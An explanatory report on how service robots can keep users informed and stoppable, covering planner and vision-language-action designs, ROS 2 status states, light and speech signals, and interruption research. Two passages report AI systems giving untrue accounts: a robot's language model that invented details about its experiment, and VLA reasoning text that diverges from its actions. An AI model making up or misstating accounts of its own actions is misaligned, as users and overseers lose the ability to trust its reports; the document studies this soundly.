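# Keeping users informed of what a service robot is doing and able to stop it: design, tests and evidence

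## What a user needs to see and do while a robot works

A service robot does useful tasks for people or equipment outside industrial production, such as vacuuming a living room, carrying plates through a restaurant or taking linen up to a hospital ward. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines it as a robot that "performs useful tasks for humans or equipment". The 2012 standard also excluded industrial automation, but the 2021 standard does not, as the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, explains in *Definition Service Robots 2026*. The exclusion is still worth keeping when the subject is users, because a restaurant, unlike a factory, cannot train everyone who comes near its robots. The number of service robots is growing fast. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts shipments of professional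 models at almost 250,000 in 2025, and sales of consumer models rose by 37%.

The user is the person who gave the robot its task or the person it serves. Users did not build the robot and are often doing something else while it works. They need a way to learn what it is doing and to stop or correct it.

Suppose someone doing paperwork at a kitchen table says to a robot, "Bring me the can of lemon soda." There are two cans on the counter, an unopened lemon soda and a half-full melon soda that stands open next to a laptop. The robot's arm reaches towards the melon soda. If the gripper closes on that can, soda will spill into the laptop.

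### From a request to motion

The task is to fetch the lemon soda, and a step is one action within it, such as driving to the counter or grasping the can. In many current robots, one piece of software chooses the steps and another produces the movements.

The planner, the software that chooses the robot's steps, is now often a language model, usually one that takes in camera images as well as text. Early versions worked from a fixed set of skills. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes how SayCan checked the language model's proposals against what the robot was able to do, and how Inner Monologue fed success reports, scene descriptions and human feedback back into the model's text. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) fitted the newer designs into a single loop in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*.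 The planner receives the request and a view of the scene, and writes one short instruction, such as "pick up the lemon soda". A second model moves the arm. Then control returns to the planner, which gets a fresh view and writes the next instruction. The trigger can be a timer, a detector that checks whether the step has succeeded, or a duration that the planner estimated beforehand. Because every call to the planner uses computation, Hu and colleagues recommend setting the timer to 4 to 8 seconds, during which the robot may complete a whole reach for a can.

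The second model is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. According to Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, developers start with a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, then train it further on robot data. At each pass, the network takes in the current images, the instruction and usually the robot's joint positions, and outputs a short run of future movements called a chunk. Large VLAs complete only a few passes a second, so each chunk has to cover the time between passes. A screen can show the user the planner's instruction, which is text, but the simplest VLAs produce no words between the instruction and the movement, so nothing equally readable inside them corresponds to "the can on the left". Some newer VLAs write out a subtask or draw a box around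 an object before they move.

Dividing the work between a planner and a VLA improves results. Hu and colleagues had a real two-armed robot put fruit on plates of the matching colour. Over five trials, it placed 12 of 15 fruits correctly with their best planner set-up, 9 with a naive one and 3 with the VLA alone. Fifteen fruits is a small sample, but a thousand simulated trials per set-up on long tasks gave the same order: 67%, 41% and 25%. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes another arrangement, in which a general-purpose Google model controls a four-legged robot with an arm, which learned to step on the pedal of a bin and throw away soda cans. Kadam and Parsa note that models of this kind plan the task and then write and run control code, whereas a VLA outputs movements.

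The wrong reach in the kitchen could have had several causes. Speech recognition may have turned "lemon" into "melon". The planner may have had the right word but picked the wrong can in the image. Or the VLA may have received the correct instruction and still steered the arm to the melon soda. Someone at the kitchen table would see the same wrong reach in each case, but a status display (a screen, light or app that shows the robot's current state, step or fault) would help tell them apart. After a speech recognition error, it might read "fetching melon soda", whereas after a VLA error it would read "fetching lemon soda" while the arm went to the other can.

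### Why the robot cannot do without its user

Robots can already catch some of their own mistakes, which spares users from having to do it. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a planner that follows continuous video so that a robot can track its progress and adapt if something goes wrong. In one of Hu and colleagues' runs, the real robot put a fruit in the wrong place and then recovered.

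The success detector in Hu and colleagues' loop cannot catch a misheard order, because it checks only whether the robot has completed the instruction that the planner wrote. If a misheard order leads the planner to write "pick up the melon soda", even a flawless detector will confirm success when the gripper lifts the melon soda. Better cameras would not change this, because the robot has no record of what the user meant. The robot can ask for confirmation, but then the user is doing the checking again.

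Real detectors are flawed too, and robots do sometimes choose the wrong object. In a test from *FIT-MAC* (2026), the instruction was to pick up the bowl next to the cookie box. An object detector proposed several bowls, a vision-language model chose the one next to the ramekin, and the controller grasped that bowl as directed. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) reports the same pattern with personal belongings. The software marked a look-alike in the camera image, and the robot handled that object instead. The mistaken choice was marked in an image before the gripper arrived, so a display could have shown it to someone who knew which object was meant.

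VLAs can also carry on when the task no longer makes sense. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a stress test built on a widely used simulation benchmark, the testers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and the robot still went through the motions of grasping it. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot fetched the salad dressing as before. Kadam and Parsa cite a second stress test in which many models largely ignored the instruction. These results concern VLAs acting alone. A planner watching the video might well notice an empty gripper, but it would have more trouble noticing that the gripper held the wrong object.

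*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) sorted 180 failures by type. Misaligned grasps were the most common, at 32%. Mismatches between instruction and action made up 10%, and misread references or spatial relations another 6%. The last two types are the errors for which a robot most needs its user, and together they account for perhaps one in six failures, at least in laboratory trials, where no one gave unclear spoken orders from another room.

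### From noticing to halting

To save the laptop, the person at the table must notice that the arm is moving, understand that it is heading for the wrong can, decide to intervene and use a control. After that, they can only wait for the robot to halt. The control may be a phrase, an app or, as in a restaurant study described in a later section, a single button. It may cancel the task, trigger an emergency stop or redirect the robot. A cancel asks the robot's ordinary software to end the current task. An emergency stop is for averting danger. It stops hazardous motion and stays engaged until someone deliberately resets it. A redirect changes the running task with a correction or new instruction, such as "the other can".

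Each link takes time, and the times add up. The intervention prevents the error only if

*noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + halting < time left before harm*

with both sides measured from the moment when the mistake first becomes perceptible. A fast emergency stop shortens only the last term. It is no help to a user who looks up after the can has tipped.

This table uses invented numbers to show how the sum works. The gripper closes on the open can 6 seconds after the arm starts to move.

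| Seconds (invented) | Cancel button in a phone app | Spoken "stop" | App button, with the chosen can lit up 2 s before the arm moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Understand | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Decide | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Act | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Halt | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 6.8 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Time left before harm | 6.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Result | spill | no spill | no spill |

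Even a user who makes no mistakes with the phone app is 0.8 seconds too late to stop the robot. A spoken command removes the time spent fumbling with the phone. Lighting up the can is a form of target highlighting, which is any signal that marks the object or place the robot is about to act on. The user takes just as long to respond but can start sooner. A slower arm would also give the user more time, but it would make every correct errand slower.

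The margins are small, and average times make them look safer than they are. If a user who stops the robot by voice takes 3.0 seconds to notice the problem instead of 2.5, the total is 6.1 seconds and the soda spills. Someone deep in paperwork may take ten seconds or never look up, and no control is good enough in that case. Noticing is the one term with no upper limit, so a design that works for a person watching the robot can fail when the same person's back is turned. The halting term includes several delays inside the robot, which are covered in the section on safe stopping.

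### Perceiving, understanding and predicting

The first links of the chain depend on situation awareness. The best-known account of it, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels. At the first level, a person perceives the relevant facts, such as that the arm is moving left. At the second, the person understands what those facts mean for their goal. In this example, the can on the left is melon soda, and the request was for lemon. At the third, the person predicts what will happen next, which here is that the gripper will close and the laptop will get wet.

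A person can have the lower levels without the higher ones. Early in a reach, an arm passing over the open can on its way to the closed one looks much like an arm going for the open can, so someone who sees the motion clearly may still need another second to tell which can it is reaching for. Someone who has understood the mistake may do nothing because they expect the robot to correct itself. That is a failure of prediction, and a natural one if the robot corrected itself yesterday.

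Transparency is how well a robot lets people perceive, understand and predict what it does. More information does not always make a robot more transparent. For example, a screen full of joint angles doesn't help the person at the table see whether the robot is reaching for the lemon or the melon.

Whether the person looks up at the robot depends partly on trust. John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition, the one most researchers know, treats trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour. A person who carries on with paperwork while the arm moves is relying on the robot, but may be doing so because of a deadline rather than trust. Research on robots often blurs these terms. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (de Souza, Sousa and colleagues,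 2025) reviewed 34 articles on trust in robots and found that ten didn't define trust and only six used Lee and See's definition. Two studies that both report "higher trust" may therefore have measured different things.

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the robot is. When people trust the robot too much, they stop checking and the noticing term grows. When they trust it too little, they stop it while it is acting correctly, or stand over it when they could have fetched the can themselves. Calibration is hard when errors are rare. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. Nobody will watch the other 9,900 movements to catch them. A single overall level of trust would be less useful to the user than knowing that the robot is dependable with one can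 on the counter and much less so with two similar ones.

### Who sees what, and who can reach which control

The kitchen has one person in it, but the same errand in a care home lounge may involve four people, each of whom knows a different part of what is happening.

The resident who asked for the soda is the user, and only they know that it should be lemon. A visitor on the next sofa is a bystander, meaning someone near the robot who neither gave it the task nor receives its service. The visitor sees the arm and the can but never heard the request, so they cannot tell that it is the wrong soda. A bystander can recognise danger, such as an arm swinging towards a child, but may not have an app or an account, or know the right phrase, so the stop control has to be on the robot or in plain sight.

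Staff members know the robot's routines and where its stop button is, but they may be two rooms away. Their training also varies. IFR classifies a service robot as professional if it requires a trained operator and as a consumer robot if it does not. It counts care robots that laypeople can use as consumer robots, even when they work in professional care centres, and its laypeople include professional caregivers with no specific training in robots. The people responsible for the service may also be elsewhere. *Robotics* (ISO 31101), a standard on managing the safety of services that robots provide, is aimed at facility operators, service providers and safety managers, who set the rules for the robot's errands but will probably never watch them.

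The fourth person is a remote supervisor, possibly in another city, who follows the robot through its cameras and status data and can cancel the task or take over the arm. Companies shipped about 7,000 full-size humanoid robots in 2025, and IFR observes that humanoids still often require human teleoperation. The supervisor may see the planner's current instruction, which nobody in the lounge can see, and so could be the first to read "melon soda". But the supervisor may not have heard the resident say "lemon" and cannot press the button on the robot's body. The network also delays both the picture sent to the supervisor and the command sent back to the robot.

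## Choosing what the status display shows

One status display may have to serve people who need different information. In a care home lounge, a resident might want to know whether a soda is coming, a visitor whether the robot's arm is about to swing round, and a remote supervisor why the robot has not moved for a minute. The designer has to decide which states to show, in how much detail and on which device, and how to alert someone who is looking elsewhere when the state changes.

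### Which states to show

Baraka and Veloso (2018), in *Mobile Service Robot State Revealing through Expressive Lights*, chose which information to keep for CoBot, a wheeled robot that carried objects and escorted visitors around a university building. They started with its software variables, such as speed, battery level, planned path and sensor faults, and kept only what would matter to people who dealt with the robot. The result was ten conditions, each either true or false at any moment. For example, "Blocked by an obstacle" is true when CoBot is on its way somewhere and something stands in its path.

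Several conditions can apply to a robot at once. CoBot could not press lift buttons, so it could be escorting a visitor and asking for help at the lift at the same time. A strip of lights can show only one message, or a few at most, so Baraka and Veloso ranked the conditions: blocked first, then asking for help, then escorting. Asking for help outranked escorting because the escort could not continue until someone pressed the button. The same order suits the kitchen. If a chair is keeping the robot from the counter, the display should show that the chair is in the way before it shows anything about the soda.

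They also merged conditions that could share a light signal. An obstacle, a faulty part and a user interrupting the task on the touch screen all fell into one "interrupted" class, because they reasoned that a screen or a voice could add the cause. The single class is enough for someone passing in a corridor, but the user needs the cause, because moving a chair and calling for repairs are different jobs. For a robot that fetches things, it makes sense to sort the reasons for standing still by what they require of people. A waiting robot will carry on by itself, a blocked robot is still trying but may not succeed, and a robot that needs help will stay where it is until somebody acts.

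### Where the data come from

Many robots run on ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, an open-source collection of robot software. It handles long-running jobs as "actions", which a status display can read from directly. ROS's *Understanding actions* explains that an action consists of a goal, feedback and a result. One program, the client, sends the goal, such as a position on the map. Another, the server, carries out the goal, sending back a stream of feedback, such as the distance left to drive, and a result when the job ends. The client can cancel the goal before the job ends.

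The server also publishes each goal's state, separately from the feedback. ROS's *GoalStatus* defines seven states. A goal is "accepted" while it awaits execution, "executing" while the server works on it, and "canceling" once the server has accepted a request to cancel it. It ends as "succeeded", as "canceled" if it ended after an outside request, or as "aborted" if the server ended it without one. The seventh state, "unknown", means the software has not set the status properly.

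Programmers wrote these names for other programmers, who can still find them puzzling. In *What does "ACCEPTED" and "CANCELING" states do in the action state machine?*, a question on the Open Robotics forum, a developer who had read the documentation was still "a little bit confused" about cancelling. The table translates the states into invented messages for the kitchen errand, and its third column lists the information the display needs besides the goal state.

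| What is happening | Goal state in ROS 2 | Other data needed | Message to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot has the request but has not started | Accepted | None | Lemon soda: starting soon |
| It is driving to the counter | Executing | Current step | Going to the counter for your lemon soda |
| The arm is reaching for a can | Executing | Current step | Trying to pick up the lemon soda |
| Waiting: a child is crossing its path | Executing | Obstacle sensor | Waiting for someone to pass. You don't need to do anything |
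| Blocked: a chair is in the way | Executing | Time blocked, attempts to get past | Something is in the way. Trying another route |
| Needs help: there is no other route | Executing | Failed attempts, camera label for the obstacle | Please move the chair by the counter |
| Cancelling: the user has cancelled and the arm is still moving | Canceling | Joint speeds | Cancelling. The arm is still moving |
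| The cancelled task has ended and the arm is at rest | Canceled | Joint speeds, gripper sensor | Cancelled. The robot is still and its gripper is empty |
| The robot has given up | Aborted | Error code | Could not find the lemon soda |
| Stopped: someone has pressed the emergency stop | None of its own | State of the stop circuit | Emergency stop is on. Someone must reset it before the robot can move |
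| The user has taken the can | Succeeded | Gripper sensor | Lemon soda delivered |
| The display has lost contact | Last state received | Age of the last message | No contact since 14:02. The robot may still be moving |

Five of these rows share the state "executing". A display that showed only goal states would look the same whether the robot was making progress or had been stuck behind a chair for ten minutes. The emergency stop has no goal state, so the display has to get its status from another source.

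"Canceling" needs its own message because accepting a request to cancel is different from having stopped. If the screen changes to "Cancelled" as soon as the user presses the button, the user may reach for the can while the arm is still moving. (A later section covers what the robot does in between.)

"Aborted" can mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting a failure when the robot has only done as the user asked. In the ROS tutorial, a simulated turtle receives an order to turn while it is still carrying out an earlier one, and the server aborts the earlier goal. If a robot that fetches things works the same way and its user says "the other can", a literal display will report the first goal as aborted. The tutorial warns that other servers may reject or queue the new goal, so the designer has to find out which of these the robot does.

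"Succeeded" can also mislead, because it refers to one goal and an errand usually contains several. The navigation software reports success when the robot reaches the counter, before anyone has received a soda.

### How much detail to give

Navigation software reports far more than goal states. In the documentation for Nav2, ROS 2's navigation software, *NavigateToPose Action* lists the feedback available during a drive, including the robot's position, the time elapsed, the estimated time and distance remaining, and the number of "recoveries", which are manoeuvres to get past an obstacle or a failure. Steve's announcement, *Navigation Action Feedback & Rviz2 Plugin!*, gives a rate of about 100 position updates a second.

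Little of this belongs on a layperson's display in raw form, but it can determine which message appears. A rising recovery count is a good reason to switch from "Going to the counter" to "Something is in the way". Error codes also need translating. Nav2 uses the code TF_ERROR when it fails to work out positions, which the display could show as "The robot has lost track of where it is". Some manufacturers do part of this translation. The navigation message documented in *ActionStatus*, from the robot maker Fourier, includes a readable description alongside the numerical status code.

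The display can show a summary and let people open the details if they want them. *Hector UI* (Fabian and von Stryk, 2023) describes a control screen for rescue and inspection robots that sums up the condition of all the robot's components as OK, WARNING or ERROR. Clicking on the summary opens the details. A care home robot could likewise show the resident a plain message, which the technician could open to see the name of the failed sensor.

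Bystanders may need details that the user can do without. CoBot had a second strip of lights around its base that signalled its next turn and its speed, which is useful to someone sharing the corridor but not to a user waiting in an office upstairs. However, red meant fast on this strip and blocked on the one on the robot's body. Baraka and Veloso tested only the body strip with users, so it isn't known whether people confused the two meanings.

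### Screens, lights and phones

Words are the clearest signal when people can read them. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people short online videos of a four-legged robot and had them predict its next action from six options. With no signal, viewers were right about 14% of the time, roughly as often as by guessing. Body movements such as leaning raised this to 44%, lights to 58%, spoken phrases to 82% and text on the robot to 88%. Adding a second signal that agreed with the words did not improve accuracy. The setup favored text, because the display was large and in plain view in every video, and phrases such as "TURNING LEFT" nearly repeated the answer options.

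People across a hall cannot read a robot's screen, and they cannot replay speech once it ends, so Baraka and Veloso turned to lights. In an online study, 42 people watched nine videos showing CoBot from a distance, with no speech and nothing legible on its screen, and chose one of four explanations for its behaviour. Those who saw the lights on chose correctly 75.7% of the time, compared with 56.1% for those who saw the same scenes with the lights off. Even with the lights on, viewers chose wrongly about a quarter of the time, although the correct explanation was among the options.

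People interpreted a robot's lights less accurately in person than on video. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) compared an LED strip on a mobile robot with a small humanoid riding on top, which talked, gestured and turned its head. They showed videos to 97 people online and the robot itself to 139 museum visitors in Munich. Average scores for correct interpretation fell from 0.65 online to 0.35 in the museum, with the largest drop for the lights. Schreiter and colleagues suspect noise, distractions and poor viewing angles. Online viewers could also replay the videos, which may explain some of the gap. People busy with something else would probably have done even worse than the museum visitors, who had come to watch and heard a sound at the start of each signal.

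| Message | Understood from lights | Understood from the talking humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Error (pulsing red) | 77% | 91% |
| Request for attention (pulsing white) | 39% | 85% |
| About to turn (sweeping yellow) | 33% | 77% |

Red did best because people already know it from traffic lights and household devices, but they take it to mean only that something is wrong. The robot used the same pulsing red when a forklift blocked its way, and 77% of participants took that for an error too. The questionnaire did not offer "blocked" as an answer, so the test could not have detected anyone who understood the difference.

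Lights may be most useful for getting people to look at a screen. Baraka and Veloso parked the robot CoBot by a lift with a request on its screen to press the button. When the robot's lights were flashing, 17 of 30 passers-by helped, compared with 7 of 30 when the lights were off. The text was the same both times, so the lights must have drawn attention to the request or made it seem current. Much of the difference came from one floor, where 7 of 10 people helped with the lights on and 1 of 10 with them off. On the other two floors together, the counts were 10 of 20 and 6 of 20. The effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

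A phone app can show full sentences to a user in another room and vibrate when something changes, but visitors don't have the app, and it depends on the network. None of these studies tested a phone app, so the case for one is based only on reasoning. A home robot could reasonably have a light to get people's attention, a screen to explain why, and an app that shows the same text to a user who has left the room.

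The devices then have to show the same status, which is easiest if they all read from one record of the robot's state. Hector UI does this within a single screen. One piece of software tracks which actions are running, and every button and indicator reads from it. When an action starts, every button for it becomes a cancel button.

### Drawing attention to a change

Hector UI sensibly saves its most noticeable changes for the start and end of an action, since people learn to ignore a display that moves all the time and may miss changes on one that never moves. When the robot starts an action, a small panel slides in from the top of the screen, because sudden appearance and movement both draw the eye. While the action runs, only a small progress bar and an optional line of text change. When it ends, the panel turns green for success, orange for cancelled or red for failed. The operator can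 look at something else while the action runs and will still notice when it ends.

The emergency stop has its own indicator, which appears at the bottom centre of the main view whenever at least one stop is engaged and expands to show which. Keeping it separate from the task panel makes sense, since a robot can have a task in progress while an emergency stop is engaged. The screen also has a software stop switch, but Fabian and von Stryk advise against using it in critical situations because its command travels over an ordinary network and may not arrive. The physical stops act independently and only report their state to the screen.

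Hector UI also changes the colour of the whole interface to match the operating mode, for example blue when the robot is autonomous and orange when someone is driving it. Operators still sometimes thought the gamepad controlled the arm when it was driving the robot, and they drove the robot into things. Fabian and von Stryk therefore gave manipulation its own mode and colour scheme.

Hector UI's users are trained operators who sit at a monitor and follow the robot throughout its mission, although its designers also intended it for operators without a robotics background. Teams used it in competitions from 2017 to 2023, where it did very well, but Fabian and von Stryk report no controlled comparison with another interface. An unobtrusive status bar that suits an operator at a monitor may not be noticeable enough for someone doing paperwork with their back to the robot.

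A change of colour alone is probably too weak to alert people who are not watching. Baraka and Veloso asked 38 people with backgrounds in robotics, design or engineering to choose light patterns for CoBot. For a blocked path, the most popular pattern was a red light that came on quickly and faded slowly, and the least popular was a plain colour change. These are only preferences, and the differences between patterns for this scenario could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Baraka and Veloso's idea of making the signal more noticeable the longer the robot is blocked seems worth adopting with any pattern, because it avoids alarming the user about an obstacle, such as a chair, that somebody moves a few seconds later.

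The same group liked red and green best for a progress bar. Baraka and Veloso chose bright green on a faint dark blue instead, because red already meant blocked and had confused people when the robot was in use, and because colour-blind people often cannot tell red from green.

### When the display and the robot disagree

A display that is easy to read can still be wrong. The simplest display to build shows the planner's latest instruction, but "Picking up the lemon soda" then means only that the planner has ordered the action. A display can also be wrong if it relies on software that predicts the results of the robot's actions. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) gives examples in which a robot's model predicted that a grasp would succeed when it did not, or that a door would be closed when it was open, and the robot then acted on the mistake and got stuck. A display based on those predictions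 would have shown the door as closed.

The display can accurately show "Trying to pick up" as soon as the arm starts moving, but it should show "Holding the can" only after the gripper sensor confirms the grip. The sensor can't distinguish a lemon can from a melon one, so a later section covers marking the chosen can.

Stale data are harder to spot, because an old message looks like a new one. If the connection drops while the phone shows "Waiting for someone to pass", the phone may still show it when the arm is over the laptop. Hector UI prints the frame rate and delay in the corner of each camera picture, which helps an operator, but most other people wouldn't know what the figures mean. Fourier's status message carries a time stamp, so an app can check the message's age for them and replace it with a warning when it gets too old. This works only if the robot's clock and the phone's agree.

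Progress bars promise something that the robot often does not know. ROS's *locomotor_msgs*, the documentation for an older navigation package, calculates progress as

*percent complete = distance travelled ÷ (distance travelled + estimated distance remaining)*

and warns that the figure can go down. Suppose the robot has driven 6 metres and has 2 to go, so the bar stands at 75%. Then it finds the doorway blocked, and the new route is 10 metres long. The bar drops to 6 ÷ 16, or about 38%. A designer could hide this by freezing the bar at 75%, but the user would then wonder why the last quarter was taking so long. It is better to let the bar drop and explain why: "Taking a longer way round".

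Progress on a drive can be measured by distance, but a grasp may take one attempt or five, and a wait for someone to move a chair has no predictable length. Baraka and Veloso used their progress signal only for processes with a known goal, such as an escort or a battery charge. For the rest of the errand, showing the current step and the time it has taken so far is less misleading than a progress bar.

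Unlike fixed messages, status text from a language model can be fluent and untrue. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (2025) describes a robot whose language model had received the background to an experiment in a vehicle. When testers asked the robot why it was there, it consistently invented details about the set-up and the researchers. The team told the model not to make things up. A prepared script could not have done the model's job, which was to answer questions that nobody had foreseen.

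The reasoning a VLA writes before it moves can differ from what it then does, even though the same network produces both, so the text is a less reliable source for the display than it seems. *Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "faithfulness gap" for cases where the model writes one plan and its movements produce a different outcome. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) looked for a related problem in self-driving software by comparing a driving model on 200 scenes before and after extra training that rewarded good driving. After the training, the model often drove better even where its written reasoning had stayed the same or got worse, which suggests that the text was only loosely connected to the driving. When they trained a model to avoid contradictions between the scene, the reasoning and the action, its faithfulness score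 was 4% higher than that of the best existing method.

Foutter and colleagues point out that even perfectly consistent text may be a justification made up after the model chose its action. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know why a model acts as it does, but less for a status display, because the person at the table mainly needs the text to match what the arm is doing. The safest approach is to fill fixed sentences with measured facts, such as the current step and the gripper's state. A language model can still help with the phrasing, but it should not supply the facts.

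Designers cannot count on users to notice a mismatch between a robot's signals. Some videos in Cohen and colleagues' study contained contradictory signals, such as text announcing a right turn while the robot's body turned left. Viewers of those videos were no less confident in their predictions than when the robot gave no signal, and their trust in it fell only slightly.

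## Deciding when the robot should speak about its progress

A status display is no use to someone who isn't looking at it. A spoken progress report can reach a person doing paperwork with their back to the robot, even if their phone is in another room. But speech interrupts them, and if they catch only the word "soda", they can't look back to see which soda it was. Everyone else hears the report too in a shared space such as a care home lounge.

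### Reaching someone who is busy

In *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with "Busy" Customers*, Nukala, Sushma and colleagues (2025) had 24 people play a typing game on their phones while Temi, a wheeled robot with a screen, brought them drinks. In the first part, Temi came with one cup, waited ten seconds and left. When it did this silently, 19 of the 24 failed to notice it arrive, according to interviews afterwards, although the experimenters had told them to expect it once per round. The game penalised them for looking up, so restaurant customers, who face no such penalty, might notice the robot more often. A short sound on arrival got people's attention, but Nukala and colleagues do not report how many noticed it, and the sound did not significantly change any of the participants' ten ratings.

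In the second part, Temi made the same sound, then indicated which of two cups the participant should take. It used speech, a picture and text on its screen, small movements (a slight bow, then a turn that brought the correct cup closer), or all three at once.

| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Silent arrival, one cup | Small movements | Screen | Speech | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the robot's goals | 3.04 | 2.92 | 3.67 | 4.12 | 4.25 |
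| We worked together fluently | 2.96 | 2.96 | 3.50 | 3.79 | 3.62 |
| The robot was intelligent | 2.96 | 3.00 | 3.38 | 3.62 | 3.79 |
| We shared the same goals | 3.12 | 2.79 | 3.54 | 3.46 | 3.92 |
| I was satisfied with the service | 3.08 | 2.58 | 3.62 | 3.58 | 3.62 |

Few of these differences are statistically significant. Speech scored significantly higher than the silent arrival on understanding and fluency, and speech combined with the screen scored significantly higher than the silent arrival on understanding, intelligence and shared goals. The screen alone did not differ significantly from the silent arrival on any rating, and the combination did not differ significantly from speech or the screen alone. The silent arrival is also a poor baseline, because it had neither the sound nor the message and involved only one cup.

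The comparison with small movements is fairer because the sound and the two cups were the same. With all three signals, 23 of 24 people took the right cup, compared with 11 of 24 when the robot only moved. Speech also did significantly better than movement on this measure.

Speech scored higher than the screen on understanding, but not significantly, so the ratings don't support Nukala and colleagues' conclusion that the screen was the best way to show which cup to take. Their interviews do support having a screen, because participants could glance at it when it suited them but had to remember a spoken instruction until they were ready to act, and one person had trouble telling left from right. The sensible arrangement is for the robot to speak and leave the same message on its screen.

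### What an interruption costs the listener

The best-known measurements come from office-style work. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people short computer tasks, such as adding numbers or answering questions about a passage. From time to time a second task, such as choosing a headline for a news story, took over the screen. It appeared midway through a task for half the participants and between tasks for the other half.

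Interruptions midway through a task made people 3% to 27% slower at it, with the largest slowdown in adding and counting and the smallest in filling in a form. People in this group also made about two errors in every ten tasks, compared with one in ten for the other group. They rated the interruptions 31% to 106% more annoying, and their anxiety rose nearly twice as much over the session.

People in the first group made more errors throughout, including in tasks that were not interrupted. Bailey and Konstan suggest that these people were holding some attention in reserve for the next interruption. If the same is true of robots, one that talks a lot could take up some of its user's attention even while it is silent.

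These figures probably overstate how much a progress report would slow people down. The second task hid the first, took about 20 seconds and required an answer, whereas "Your soda will be here in two minutes" takes about three seconds to say and needs no answer. The finding about timing is more likely to apply to progress reports. The second task did not slow people down when it was delayed until a gap, which was often only a few seconds away.

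Badly timed interruptions may disrupt physical work less than mental work. Banerjee, Silva and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior*, had 42 people build wooden structures while a mobile robot came in to ask for help. The robot approached at random moments, at moments chosen by a hidden person, or at moments chosen by software that tracked the builder's gaze, posture and nearby objects. Better timing did not significantly increase how much people built, but they rated the robot as more considerate, and the robot wasted less time. The paper cites earlier research that offers a plausible explanation: a physical task stays visible during an interruption, so people can choose when to switch. Someone chopping vegetables may therefore mind a talking robot less than someone adding up receipts.

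### Which events are worth a sentence

Few people would want a robot to announce every step of an errand, because even a simple errand can have many. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes recordings of a home robot doing jobs such as putting a cup in the sink, in which the planner changed state about 12 times per run. Step-by-step reports may still help people who are following the work. *Morae* (2025) describes software that operates a computer on a person's behalf and gives audio feedback at each step. Its users, who were following the work rather than doing something else, rated their awareness of its actions at 6.2 on average, compared with 4.9 and 3.5 for two other programs. The programs differed in more than their audio, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference.

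It could instead report only changes that affect the user. Broz, Di Nuovo and colleagues (2015), in *Talking About Task Progress*, studied this for homes in which one robot stays with the user while others do the work elsewhere. The user can't watch the work, so the robot in the room has to pass on the news. Twenty-one students and staff ordered a simulated meal on a tablet and read magazines while they waited five minutes for it. Everyone tried three versions:

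- In the basic version, the robot announced only that it had placed the order and, at the end, that the meal had arrived.
- In the event version, it added after three minutes that the meal was ready and on its way.
- In the time version, it promised the meal in 7 minutes, then corrected this at the three-minute mark to 2 more minutes.

The median usefulness rating on a five-point scale was 3 for the basic version, 4 for the event version and 4.5 for the time version. The median ratings for whether the robot gave enough information about when the meal would arrive were 2, 2.5 and 5, in the same order. When participants had to choose, 79% preferred the time version, 21% preferred the event version and nobody preferred the basic version. They did not find the time version too talkative, although the robot spoke four times in five minutes. One participant "didn't really care" when the food was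 ready and cared only about when it would come.

The meal arrived earlier than the robot had first said it would, so the only correction anyone heard was to an earlier time. Broz and colleagues expect event reports to be more useful when something goes wrong, but they did not test a delay or a failure. It will also be harder for a robot that fetches things to give an accurate time, just as it is harder for it to show an accurate progress bar.

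A third policy is to speak only about problems and surprises. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), 186 people watched 16 videos of robots succeeding, making errors or being unable to do something, then rated how the robot should respond. Explaining why it had acted as it did was always one of the two highest-rated responses, except when the robot had succeeded. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025), 33 people read about a kitchen robot that did something unexpected, such as opening the dishwasher before it had collected any cups. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds that they wanted an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6).

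Gestures are a poor substitute for an explanation. *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) reports an online experiment in which a robot failed to hand over a cup slightly out of its reach. The robot's response varied across six combinations of doing nothing, moving its arm and shaking its head. Viewers wanted an explanation in every case and found the gestures confusing without one.

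However, a robot can report only the problems it detects. Wang, Liang and colleagues tested which moments a narration program would need to examine to catch the failures in their recordings. Examining only the moments when the planner changed state caught 57% of them. Adding changes in the camera picture and the robot's joints raised this to 74%, but required examining about 250 moments per run. A robot that speaks only about problems says nothing when it mistakes the melon soda for the lemon soda, and the person at the table takes the silence to mean that all is well.

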